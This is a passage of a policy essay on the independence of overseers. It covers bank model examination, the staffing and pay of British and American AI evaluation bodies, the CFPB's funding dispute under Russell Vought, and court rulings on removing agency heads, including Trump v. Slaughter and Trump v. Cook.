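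Even a bank can misread its own risk model. In January 2012, an investment unit at JPMorgan Chase adopted a model that roughly halved the unit's reported risk. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the portfolio look less volatile. The unit's trades lost more than $6 billion that year. An examiner who relied on the new figure would have thought risk was falling when it was rising.

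Supervisors can get around some of this without matching the bank's expertise. They can compare several banks' estimates for the same borrower, much as Hertzberg and colleagues used other banks' ratings in Argentina to check a loan officer's. The comparison exposes a bank that is out of line, but not an error that all the banks share. Supervisors can also back up the models with a simpler rule. Under a 2017 revision of the Basel rules, once countries have phased it in, the capital requirement a bank calculates from its models can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. If the formula requires $100 million, the bank's models can reduce that only to $72.5 million. This limit penalizes banks whose loans are safer than the formula implies, but an understaffed regulator can check it.

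### Staffing the public bodies that examine AI developers

Governments that test advanced AI systems face a wider gap, because few people can do the work and the developers are hiring them too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff, according to its parent department, DSIT. They include former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI's website.

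AISI gets around civil service pay by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, gives these annual amounts:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
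| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance adds between 63% and 101% to the base salary, which gives some idea of how far ordinary government pay falls short, but not of how far the total falls short of what a developer would offer. Developers also pay partly in shares, and governments have no equivalent.

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026. It is part of NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department, and lacks the bank regulators' general freedom to set pay. When IFP, a think tank, estimated what the centre needs, it assumed a midpoint salary of $195,200 for technical staff, which was the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. IFP argued that senior researchers would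 have to earn more, which special hiring authorities allow.

IFP put the cost of each employee at about $350,000, including benefits and overheads. CAISSI's annual allocation is $10 million, so it could afford about 28 technical staff if it spent nothing on computing or anything else. IFP estimated that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it. By comparison, Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, and the British government promised another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

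CAISSI has also struggled to keep staff. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In a body this small, three departures can remove much of its knowledge about a subject.

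The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, planned for more than 140 staff when it opened in 2024. That number includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it isn't comparable with AISI's count of technical staff.

Even skilled evaluators need access to the systems they evaluate. DSIT says AISI's access to the major developers' systems is based on agreements, and an evaluator that relies on agreements has a reason not to offend the companies that sign them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that close collaboration with industry makes it possible to share information. That is probably true, but it also means that AISI depends on the companies it evaluates. In the United States, IFP reported that the agency responsible for defending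 critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after its release.

### Buying or borrowing expertise

Higher pay creates the least dependence on the overseen party, as long as that party doesn't control the money. But it works slowly, because new staff take time to learn the work, and governments are unlikely to outbid developers for the best researchers. They don't have to, since some people will accept less money for work they consider important. The realistic aim is to pay enough that these people can tolerate the difference, perhaps with a waiting period before they join a developer.

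Temporary appointments bring in current knowledge more quickly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A researcher on a two-year tour knows how developers work today, but she may also expect to need a job with one of them soon. A secondment, in which an employer lends a member of staff, is riskier if the employer is a developer, because the person on loan still works for the company and will return to it. Secondments from universities avoid most of this risk.

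Former employees of developers pose a similar difficulty even when they have joined the government permanently. A rule could bar them from working on tests of their old employer's models, much as the 1863 law barred examiners from inspecting banks where they were directors or officers. But because there are only a few leading developers, this could exclude the only person who knows where to look. A team could let that person suggest tests and explain unfamiliar systems while others interpret the results and write the report.

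Regulators can also hire outside experts for a single task, and the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models. This works best when the regulator knows enough to choose the experts and question their conclusions. A regulator with no expertise of its own would just rely on a contractor instead of the developer, and the contractor may also want the developer's business.

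Gifts from industry are the most doubtful remedy. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund talent programmes and other work at NIST, including CAISI. The government would still pay for the centre's core work, but developers could finance the careers of people who test their models. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in a public biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits are not for AISI's tests, but a government that relies on a company's models for its biological defences will find it harder to restrict those models.

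Borrowing staff from other public overseers avoids these conflicts, and the 1986 visit to the Dallas district is the best evidence that it can work. The district could borrow 250 people because eleven other districts already employed supervisors who did the same job. Few public bodies employ people who can test an advanced AI model, so a government that waits for an emergency may have nobody to borrow. IFP lists staff loans from other federal agencies as a short-term option for CAISSI, but considers them piecemeal and too small to meet even CAISSI's minimum needs.

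## Funding regulators outside annual appropriations

A regulator needs money to hire people who understand a bank's models. Most American agencies have to ask Congress for funding every year, so legislators can cut a regulator's budget over a decision they dislike, and a firm with allies in Congress can ask them to do it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer law against banks and other lenders, doesn't depend on this yearly vote, but in 2025 its acting director tried to let its money run out.

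### How an annual budget gives legislators a hold

When an annual appropriation expires, the agency gets no new money unless Congress passes another. Its opponents therefore only have to block a bill, which is much easier than passing one. A few members of a subcommittee can also cut the agency's budget or add a rider, a clause that forbids it to spend money on a particular rule. In the condition p × L > B, a threatened cut increases B, because the regulator can protect its budget by keeping quiet.

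In 2004 Fannie Mae, a large American mortgage company, tried to use Congress's control over its regulator's budget. The regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, collected levies from Fannie Mae and its rival Freddie Mac but could not spend them until Congress approved the amount each year. While the office was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, a Senate spending bill proposed to withhold $10 million from it until it had a new director. The office concluded in a 2006 report that Fannie Mae's senior managers had told their lobbyists to seek such a clause. The investigation continued, and Fannie Mae eventually corrected its past profits by $6.3 billion. In 2008 Congress created a new regulator for the two companies that could spend its levies without annual approval.

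Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC when it tried to restrict consulting by auditors in 2000, later said that members of Congress had threatened the agency's funding over the proposal. The rule the SEC adopted that November was milder than its proposal and relied heavily on making companies disclose what they paid their auditors. Levitt's opponents had other means of pressure too, so nobody can say how much the funding threat weakened the rule.

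### Other sources of money

Each alternative to an annual appropriation removes one source of pressure and leaves another:

| Source of money | American example | Who can still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives | Legislators, every year |
| Levies set by the regulator | The OCC | Firms that can move to another regulator |
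| Fees set in legislation | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for reviewing new drugs | Firms and legislators, whenever the law needs renewing |
| Central bank earnings | The CFPB | Legislators who can change the cap, and the official who requests the money |

Some arrangements combine these. The PCAOB's levy, for example, needs the SEC's approval every year.

The FDA's drug fees come up for renewal every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with drug companies over the fees and how quickly it will review applications, then asks Congress to approve the result. This arrangement gives the agency several years of fairly predictable income, but the companies it regulates help set the terms.

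Regulators funded from central bank earnings depend least on the firms they regulate. The Federal Reserve, which funds the CFPB, earns most of its income from interest on bonds, so no bank can reduce the CFPB's income by leaving its supervision. But in profitable years the Federal Reserve sends its surplus to the Treasury, so each dollar it gives the CFPB leaves a dollar less for the government's general budget.

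### Does the source of money change what regulators do?

There is little evidence on how funding outside annual appropriations affects regulators. Comparing the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would reveal little about funding, because the two also differ in their powers, their pay and the firms they regulate. The change in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator is also a poor test, because Congress gave the new regulator wider powers along with secure funding, and the government took control of both companies within weeks.

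In Agarwal and colleagues' study of bank supervisors, local unemployment explained state regulators' leniency better than the fees they collected from banks, so the study doesn't settle the question either. It at least suggests that a regulator with its own income can still worry about the local economy or the politicians held responsible for it.

Research on the FDA shows more directly that the terms of funding can affect decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that the agency approved an unusual number of drugs just before the deadlines that came with its industry fees, and that those drugs later had more safety problems. The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of their figures. Even if the result holds, it concerns the deadlines, and a tax-funded agency with the same budget and deadlines might have behaved the same way.

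The case for separate funding therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on episodes such as Fannie Mae's. The CFPB provides a detailed test of the narrower question of whether separate funding can keep money flowing to a regulator that the president wants to close.

### The CFPB's formula

Congress created the CFPB in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Each year or quarter, the bureau's director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a cap. Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025) that Congress's appropriations committees may not review the transfers and that the director doesn't need the White House budget office to approve the bureau's financial plans.

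The cap is a fixed share of what the Federal Reserve spent on its operations in 2009, adjusted for the growth of employment costs:

Cap = share × 2009 operating expenses × growth in employment costs

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding is capped at a share of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Those expenses were $4.98 billion, and by fiscal 2025 the adjustment had raised the base to about $6.86 billion. At the original share of 12%, the bureau could draw up to $823 million. In July 2025 Congress cut the share to 6.5%, which on the same base lowers the cap by 46%, to about $446 million.

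Senate Republicans had first proposed a share of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the proposal didn't qualify for the budget procedure they were using, which needs only a simple majority. The episode suggests that standing funding makes cuts harder, because opponents must pass a law rather than block one, but a determined majority can still take away nearly half the money.

### The Supreme Court's approval

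The US Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". Trade associations for payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding broke this rule because the bureau chose its own budget and never had to return to Congress. An appeals court agreed in 2022. If the Supreme Court had also agreed, all the bureau's work would have been in doubt.

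In *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to reject the argument that the bureau's funding violates the Appropriations Clause. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that names a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. The Dodd-Frank Act names both. Thomas also noted that the first Congresses often set an upper limit and let officials decide how much to spend below it, and that they let the customs service and the post office pay their costs from the money they collected. The Constitution limits army funding to two years, which implies that other appropriations can last longer.

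The court rejected the claim that Congress had given the bureau too much freedom over its funding. It did not consider what would happen if the bureau's head used that freedom to request no money.

### An acting director who would not ask

In January 2018, Mick Mulvaney, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau during Donald Trump's first term, requested no money for one quarter, saying the bureau could live on its reserve of $177 million. Russell Vought, who became acting director in February 2025, also requested nothing at first, saying the bureau already had more than $700 million.

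Vought wanted to close the bureau. He ordered its staff to stop work, but in March 2025 Judge Jackson issued a preliminary injunction to keep it running while a staff union and consumer groups sued. Vought then requested an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. The office concluded on 7 November 2025 that "combined earnings" meant profit. The Federal Reserve's interest costs had exceeded its income since 2022, so on this reading it had no earnings to share.

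Three days later, Vought's lawyers told the court that the bureau expected to run out of money in early 2026. Vought also asked Congress for funds, under a section of the Dodd-Frank Act meant for years when the bureau needs more than the cap allows. As Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) points out, he had no assurance that Congress would agree. The bureau would have depended on the appropriations process, from which the Dodd-Frank Act had exempted it.

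The bureau does not need the White House budget office to approve its plans, but this rule did not help because Vought ran both the bureau and that office. Judge Jackson noted this in a footnote.

### What "combined earnings" means

If the Federal Reserve took in $160 billion in a year and paid $200 billion in interest, it could easily transfer $400 million to the CFPB if "earnings" means revenue, but could transfer nothing if it means profit.

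Three federal district judges have ruled that "earnings" means revenue rather than profit. Jackson ruled in Washington on 30 December 2025, Edward Davila in California in March 2026 and Ann Aiken in Oregon on 25 September 2026. They gave overlapping reasons: the word ordinarily means money earned, Congress wrote "net earnings" elsewhere in banking law when it meant what remains after costs, and a profit test would make the CFPB's income depend on interest rates. Jackson observed that under such a test the Federal Reserve might have to choose between fighting inflation and keeping the CFPB open.

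The most damaging point against the Justice Department is that its definition doesn't describe profit either, because it subtracts the Federal Reserve's interest payments but none of its other expenses. Jackson wrote that the government had not found a dictionary, accounting principle or business practice to support this. The Federal Reserve had also kept paying the bureau through its years of losses, and its chair, Jerome Powell, told Congress that the law required the payments.

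The argument for reading "earnings" as profit is that investors and companies routinely use the word that way, and the Dodd-Frank Act is a financial law. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, called Jackson's conclusion wrong and objected that she had relied on the agencies' past practice. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves without deferring to agencies. The blog also contends that reading "earnings" as revenue creates a new problem under the Constitution's rule on appropriations, because if a central bank that is losing money pays the bureau, Congress may never have approved the source of that payment. Jackson replied that the Supreme Court had already approved the funding, but the justices had not needed to decide what "combined earnings" meant.

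Even if the Justice Department had interpreted "earnings" correctly, Vought would have had a second problem, because the Federal Reserve makes the payment. According to Goodwin, Davila found no basis for the head of another agency to calculate the Federal Reserve's earnings and concluded that the director must determine how much money the bureau needs and request it. He permanently barred the bureau from relying on the Justice Department's opinion.

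Aiken went further in a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia, holding that Vought had violated the separation of powers as well as the statute. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) describes this as the first constitutional ruling in the dispute. By refusing to use the method Congress had chosen to fund the bureau, Vought, an executive official, had in effect taken over Congress's power to decide what the government spends.

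By then the Federal Reserve could afford a transfer even under the Justice Department's definition, and Vought had requested money under protest to comply with a court order. Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* explains that Aiken ruled anyway because the dispute could return the next time the Federal Reserve had losses. She did not order a transfer for fiscal 2026, which was about to end. When the article appeared, the bureau had appealed none of the three rulings, so no appeals court had tested the revenue reading. The article described an appeal as unlikely.

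### The dispute over staff

Vought's plans to dismiss staff were the subject of a separate case. In April 2025 he tried to dismiss nearly 90% of them. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington threw out Jackson's injunction in August, but in December the full court set aside the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case. The bureau then adopted a less drastic plan, which would keep 556 employees, and asked the full court to let it proceed.

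Accounts of the court's order of 19 June 2026 differ. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reported that the judges had blocked the cuts. Berry (2026), in *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, described them as upholding the injunction. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reported only that they had declined to let the plan proceed immediately.

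According to the most detailed account, by a law firm on Mondaq, the court refused to let the cuts start, but it granted the bureau's alternative request and sent the case back to Jackson to decide whether the new plan justified changing the injunction. It set her no deadline and kept the appeal open. The ruling therefore blocked the cuts for the time being but did not uphold the injunction, because the court had not yet decided whether the injunction was valid.

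The accounts also differ on the size of the cuts, apparently because they start from different totals. Keeping 556 people would be a 68% cut from the bureau's earlier workforce of 1,723, but a 53% cut from the 1,174 who remained when it submitted the plan.

On 10 July Jackson paused this part of the case at both sides' request, so that Trump's nominee for director, Brian Johnson, could review the plan if the Senate confirmed him. The injunction remains in force during the pause. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, the two sides must tell her the next day whether the pause should continue. A Senate committee approved Johnson in September on a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

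The bureau's estimates of what it needs have changed along with its legal position. In November 2025 Vought estimated that it needed $280 million for fiscal 2026, or $677 million if it had to operate at the level he said the injunction required. The larger figure was about 50% more than the new cap allowed, and Jackson noted that nobody had explained the gap. National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the bureau's chief financial officer said it could keep its current staff indefinitely under the cap, which he credited to savings and departures.

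### A bureau with money and little enforcement

The courts kept the money available, but the bureau still cut back sharply on examinations and enforcement. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* summarizes a GAO report on the period since the change of administration. The bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. Its staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026. It had typically started about 29 enforcement actions a year, but between April 2025 and October 2026 it started one, which ended in a $1 fine.

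Vought presented the change as a friendlier way to get results. He told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had contacted Bilt, a credit card company whose customers were having trouble with a change of system, and that the company had willingly fixed its problems. Salon's *The Trump administration's plan for protecting consumers* (2026) reports that Bilt's customers received mistaken debt collection notices two weeks later. One company's second mistake doesn't prove that the approach fails in general, but enforcement has fallen too much for the change to be only one of style.

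The drafters of the Dodd-Frank Act expected that Congress might withhold money from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and that the White House might interfere with its plans, so they protected its budget from outsiders. They let the director request the bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve, presumably because they assumed that a director would want the bureau to have money. The president can dismiss the director and, for a time, install an acting one without the Senate's consent, and can therefore control the budget by choosing who requests it.

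The three rulings close only part of this gap. A director must now request what is reasonably necessary, but the director still decides what that is. A director who requested a small sum and gave a plausible explanation would be much harder to challenge than Vought, who relied on a disputed definition and had said publicly that he was closing the agency.

The lawsuits also depended on outsiders able to sue and a judge able to act quickly. Jackson ruled on the funding only weeks before the bureau expected to run out of money. A regulator without an active union or sympathetic state governments might have closed before a court ruled.

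Congress could require the Federal Reserve to transfer a fixed amount to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau every quarter, so that the bureau's director would no longer have to request the money. In June 2026, all eleven Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee backed a bill to restore and lock in the bureau's funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). An automatic transfer would stop a director from underfunding the bureau by requesting too little, but the director could still leave the money unspent and the examiners idle.

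### Who holds a separately funded regulator to account?

Separate funding removes a form of pressure that is sometimes legitimate. Voters elect legislators partly to control government spending, and an annual budget requires each agency to explain itself to those legislators. In his dissent from the 2024 ruling, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's definition would let Congress give up financial control of an agency indefinitely, as long as the law named a source and a purpose for the money. A later Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to reverse that choice.

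This objection is serious, but it overstates the CFPB's freedom from Congress. The bureau's director must testify twice a year, GAO audits its accounts, and Congress cut its funding cap by nearly half in 2025. Vought himself urged the House to restrict the bureau's funding and powers further at a July 2026 hearing, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

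The objection to separate funding is stronger when the regulator is lenient. Separate funding protects a regulator that has stopped enforcing the law from legislators who want it to start again, though its defenders usually imagine a tough regulator and a legislature influenced by industry. After Democrats won the House in November 2026, they could have bargained over the CFPB's budget if it relied on annual appropriations, for instance by insisting on money that it could spend only on examinations. Because it doesn't, they can still hold hearings but can't use annual appropriations to attach conditions to its funding.

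Maxine Waters, who hopes to chair the House committee responsible for the bureau, nevertheless wants to make its independent funding permanent. According to National Law Review's *Maxine Waters' Blueprint for the House Financial Services Committee*, such a law is unlikely without support from Republicans and Trump. Her preference makes sense if she expects the bureau to face hostile majorities in Congress more often than hostile directors, but since 2025 it has had both.

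## Fixed terms and limits on dismissal

Congress originally gave the CFPB's director a five-year term and let the president dismiss the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down that limit in 2020, so Trump was able to fire the director he had inherited in February 2025. He soon put Vought, who wanted to close the bureau, in charge. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal are supposed to prevent this kind of replacement. In June 2026 the court removed most of the remaining limits on dismissing the heads of American regulators.

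### How a commission's protections depend on one another

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law, and Congress copied its design for many later agencies. The design has four parts:

- Five commissioners share the agency's powers. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them.
- Each commissioner serves seven years, and the terms end in different years.
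- No more than three commissioners may belong to the same party.
- The president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Staggered terms limit how quickly a new president can replace commissioners. With five seats and seven-year terms, a term ends about every 17 months, so a president who dismisses nobody would fill about three seats in four years, plus any that members leave early. The party limit still keeps two seats out of the president's party. The majority can outvote those two commissioners, but they see the agency's files and can object in public if the agency drops a case against one of the president's friends. In the condition p × L > B, these two commissioners raise p, the chance that a concealment comes out, while protection against dismissal lowers B, the benefit of keeping quiet.

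The first three parts do little without the fourth, the limit on dismissal. In her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that a president who can fire commissioners at will can get around the party limit by dismissing everyone from the other party. Such a president can also cut short a term of any length. When she wrote, only two of the FTC's five seats were still filled.

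A fixed term can make an official more dependent. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the comptroller of the Treasury serve for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". He reasoned that the comptroller would depend on the president, who could dismiss him, and on the Senate, which would have to approve his reappointment. An FTC commissioner who wants a second term likewise needs the president to nominate her again, so protection against dismissal is weakest near the end of her term. A long, nonrenewable term would avoid this problem.

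Research on judges suggests that the prospect of losing office changes their decisions. Pennsylvania trial judges serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no public vote on staying in office. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon reported in 2004 that these judges gave longer sentences for violent crimes as the vote approached. An official whom the president can dismiss at any time always has reason to worry about losing office. But the study concerns pressure from voters, and it can't show whether the earlier or the later sentences were better.

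### From Humphrey's Executor to Seila Law

The US Constitution sets out no procedure for removing officials other than impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required that consent.

By contrast, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) upheld limits on the president's power to fire FTC commissioners. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law allowed. The court ruled unanimously that Congress could protect commissioners because the FTC's work was partly "quasi-judicial" and partly "quasi-legislative", and so not executive. Humphrey had died before the ruling, and his estate collected the back pay.

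Humphrey was a poor example of a neutral expert. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, describes him as a Republican loyalist and former congressman with close ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated. The leading precedent for independent regulators therefore protected someone with ties to an industry his agency was supposed to watch. This supports Barkow's complaint that protection against dismissal does little to stop an industry from capturing a regulator, though it doesn't discredit such protection.

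Congress went on to create dozens of commissions with similar protections. In 1988 the court also upheld protection for an independent counsel who investigated crimes by senior officials. It then began to cut back:

- In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), it objected to two layers of protection. The SEC could remove members of the audit board only for cause, and the court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause.
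- In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it rejected protection for an agency with a single director.
- In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which now regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

None of these rulings changed the limits on dismissing members of ordinary commissions such as the FTC. In *Seila Law*, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the CFPB's constitutional problem by replacing its single director with a multimember commission.

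### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He chose one of them as the new chair, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March, while the Senate was still considering his nominee for her seat, he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance.

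Trump didn't need the firings to gain a majority, since confirming his nominee would have given Republicans three votes to two. The main effect of the firings was to remove the members most likely to dissent.

Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 that the limit on dismissing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts's argument has three main steps:

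1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. Because no president can do this alone, other officials exercise the power on the president's behalf.
2. A president can't be responsible for officials he is unable to remove. Roberts argued that the first Congress accepted this in 1789, when it set up the first government departments.
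3. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties under some 80 statutes. These are all executive powers, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them.

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputed the history. She argued that the Constitution does not address the question and that the founders disagreed about it. Congress had been creating commissions with such protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted the practice. She warned that the ruling would probably give the president control over agencies responsible for nuclear power, dangerous products and chemical accidents.

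Gorsuch shared part of Sotomayor's concern. Congress had given these agencies broad power to make rules and judge disputes, and the president now controls that power as well. Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given them so much power if it had foreseen this. He wanted courts and Congress to take those powers back, whereas Sotomayor wanted to keep the agencies independent.

### Accountable to whom?

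The argument for the ruling is that voters can punish a president but not a commissioner. Caruso (2026) complains in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, that protected officials could set policy, bring cases and judge them with no meaningful check. Roberts added that protection from the president doesn't take an agency out of politics. He quoted a 2001 article in which Kagan, now one of the dissenters, argued that insulating an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it. An overseen organization can take advantage of that influence, as Fannie Mae tried to do by using a Senate spending bill against its regulator.

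This argument is most persuasive for decisions on which voters reasonably disagree, such as how many mergers to block. It is weaker when an official investigates the president's own departments or allies. Voters can't hold a president responsible for misconduct they never hear about, and a well-timed dismissal may keep them from hearing about it. Protecting an overseer from dismissal can therefore make the president more accountable to voters, if the overseer's job is to find and report facts rather than choose policies.

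### What the ruling left open

The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes those protections as being on "precarious legal footing". If the president can also dismiss SEC commissioners at will, he has considerable power over the PCAOB, because the SEC controls its membership and budget.

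Roberts left some room to protect bodies that have no executive power. In a part of the opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as helping Congress to legislate. Congress might therefore still be able to protect a body that only discovers and reports problems. It would then have to choose between protecting an overseer from dismissal and letting it impose penalties, and an overseer that can't impose penalties needs someone else to act on its reports.

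The court also didn't decide whether the president can freely dismiss "inferior officers", who work under agency heads, or ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that she was struck by the ruling's breadth, which could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. This matters for oversight because commissioners rarely read a company's files. Examiners usually do, and those at the OCC and the FDIC are federal employees who rely on civil service law for protection.

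An early ruling favoured the employees. The Justice Department had fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor with "outstanding" performance reviews, in July 2025 without giving a reason. Judge Jesse Furman ruled the firing unlawful, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The department had relied on *Slaughter*, but Furman found that the case doesn't apply to inferior officers and that nearly two centuries of Supreme Court decisions let Congress limit their removal. The department plans to appeal, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*.

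The law firm Paul, Weiss expects some companies to use *Slaughter* to argue that an independent agency's existing rules or penalties are invalid because the agency's structure was unconstitutional. The court did not address that argument.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve's board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, and that the president may remove them only "for cause". Cook's term runs until 2038.

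In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Cook over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. The allegation came from William Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whom the president can dismiss at will under *Collins*. Lower courts let Cook stay in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend their order.

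The court refused by 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook*. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the three *Slaughter* dissenters. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the main points:

- Courts can review whether the president had cause, and can keep a governor in office while they do so.
- The president must first tell the governor what the charges are and let her respond. An exchange of written arguments and evidence may be enough.
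- The limit on dismissal is constitutional.

The government argued that cause meant any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. That reading would make the protection almost worthless, because a president can always find something to be concerned about. Cook wanted a narrower test close to the FTC's. The court rejected both and required a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It did not decide whether the allegation was true or would justify removal, and Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that Trump could try again.

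Roberts justified the exception by pointing to the First and Second Banks of the United States. These early national banks had influenced the money supply without being under the president's full control, and he saw the Federal Reserve as their successor.

Justices on both sides doubted the distinction. Thomas would have applied *Slaughter* to the Federal Reserve too, if the court had to decide the question at all. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and objected to resolving it in a few paragraphs, especially since the government had not challenged the protection. Sotomayor agreed that Congress could protect Federal Reserve governors, but asked why only monetary policy should qualify.

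She also noted that the Federal Reserve can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, a power unlike anything in the historical case for the exception. This is a particular problem for bank supervision, because a Federal Reserve governor who votes to penalize a bank has protection that an FTC commissioner who votes to penalize a retailer now lacks, although the two do similar work. Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception, that doubt about the Federal Reserve's independence could cause economic turmoil. That explains the court's caution, but not why the Constitution would treat the two officials differently.

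### What Congress can still do

Congress can make it harder for a president to use a commission as he likes, even if it can't stop him from firing the commissioners. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including taking back an agency's powers, splitting the agency up, requiring more elaborate procedures and having the Senate confirm more of its officials. Two of the options would use a commission's party balance.

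The first is a supermajority vote. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to act and has three members from the president's party and two from the other. The majority must then persuade at least one member of the minority. If the president fires both minority members, the remaining three can't act. A rule requiring four-fifths of the *sitting* members wouldn't prevent them from acting, because the three could meet it by voting unanimously.

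The second option is a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present. The National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between employers and unions, needs three members to decide cases. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, only two remained, so the board could not decide cases for most of the year. A quorum also gives the Senate some influence, because senators can refuse to confirm the nominees the agency needs.

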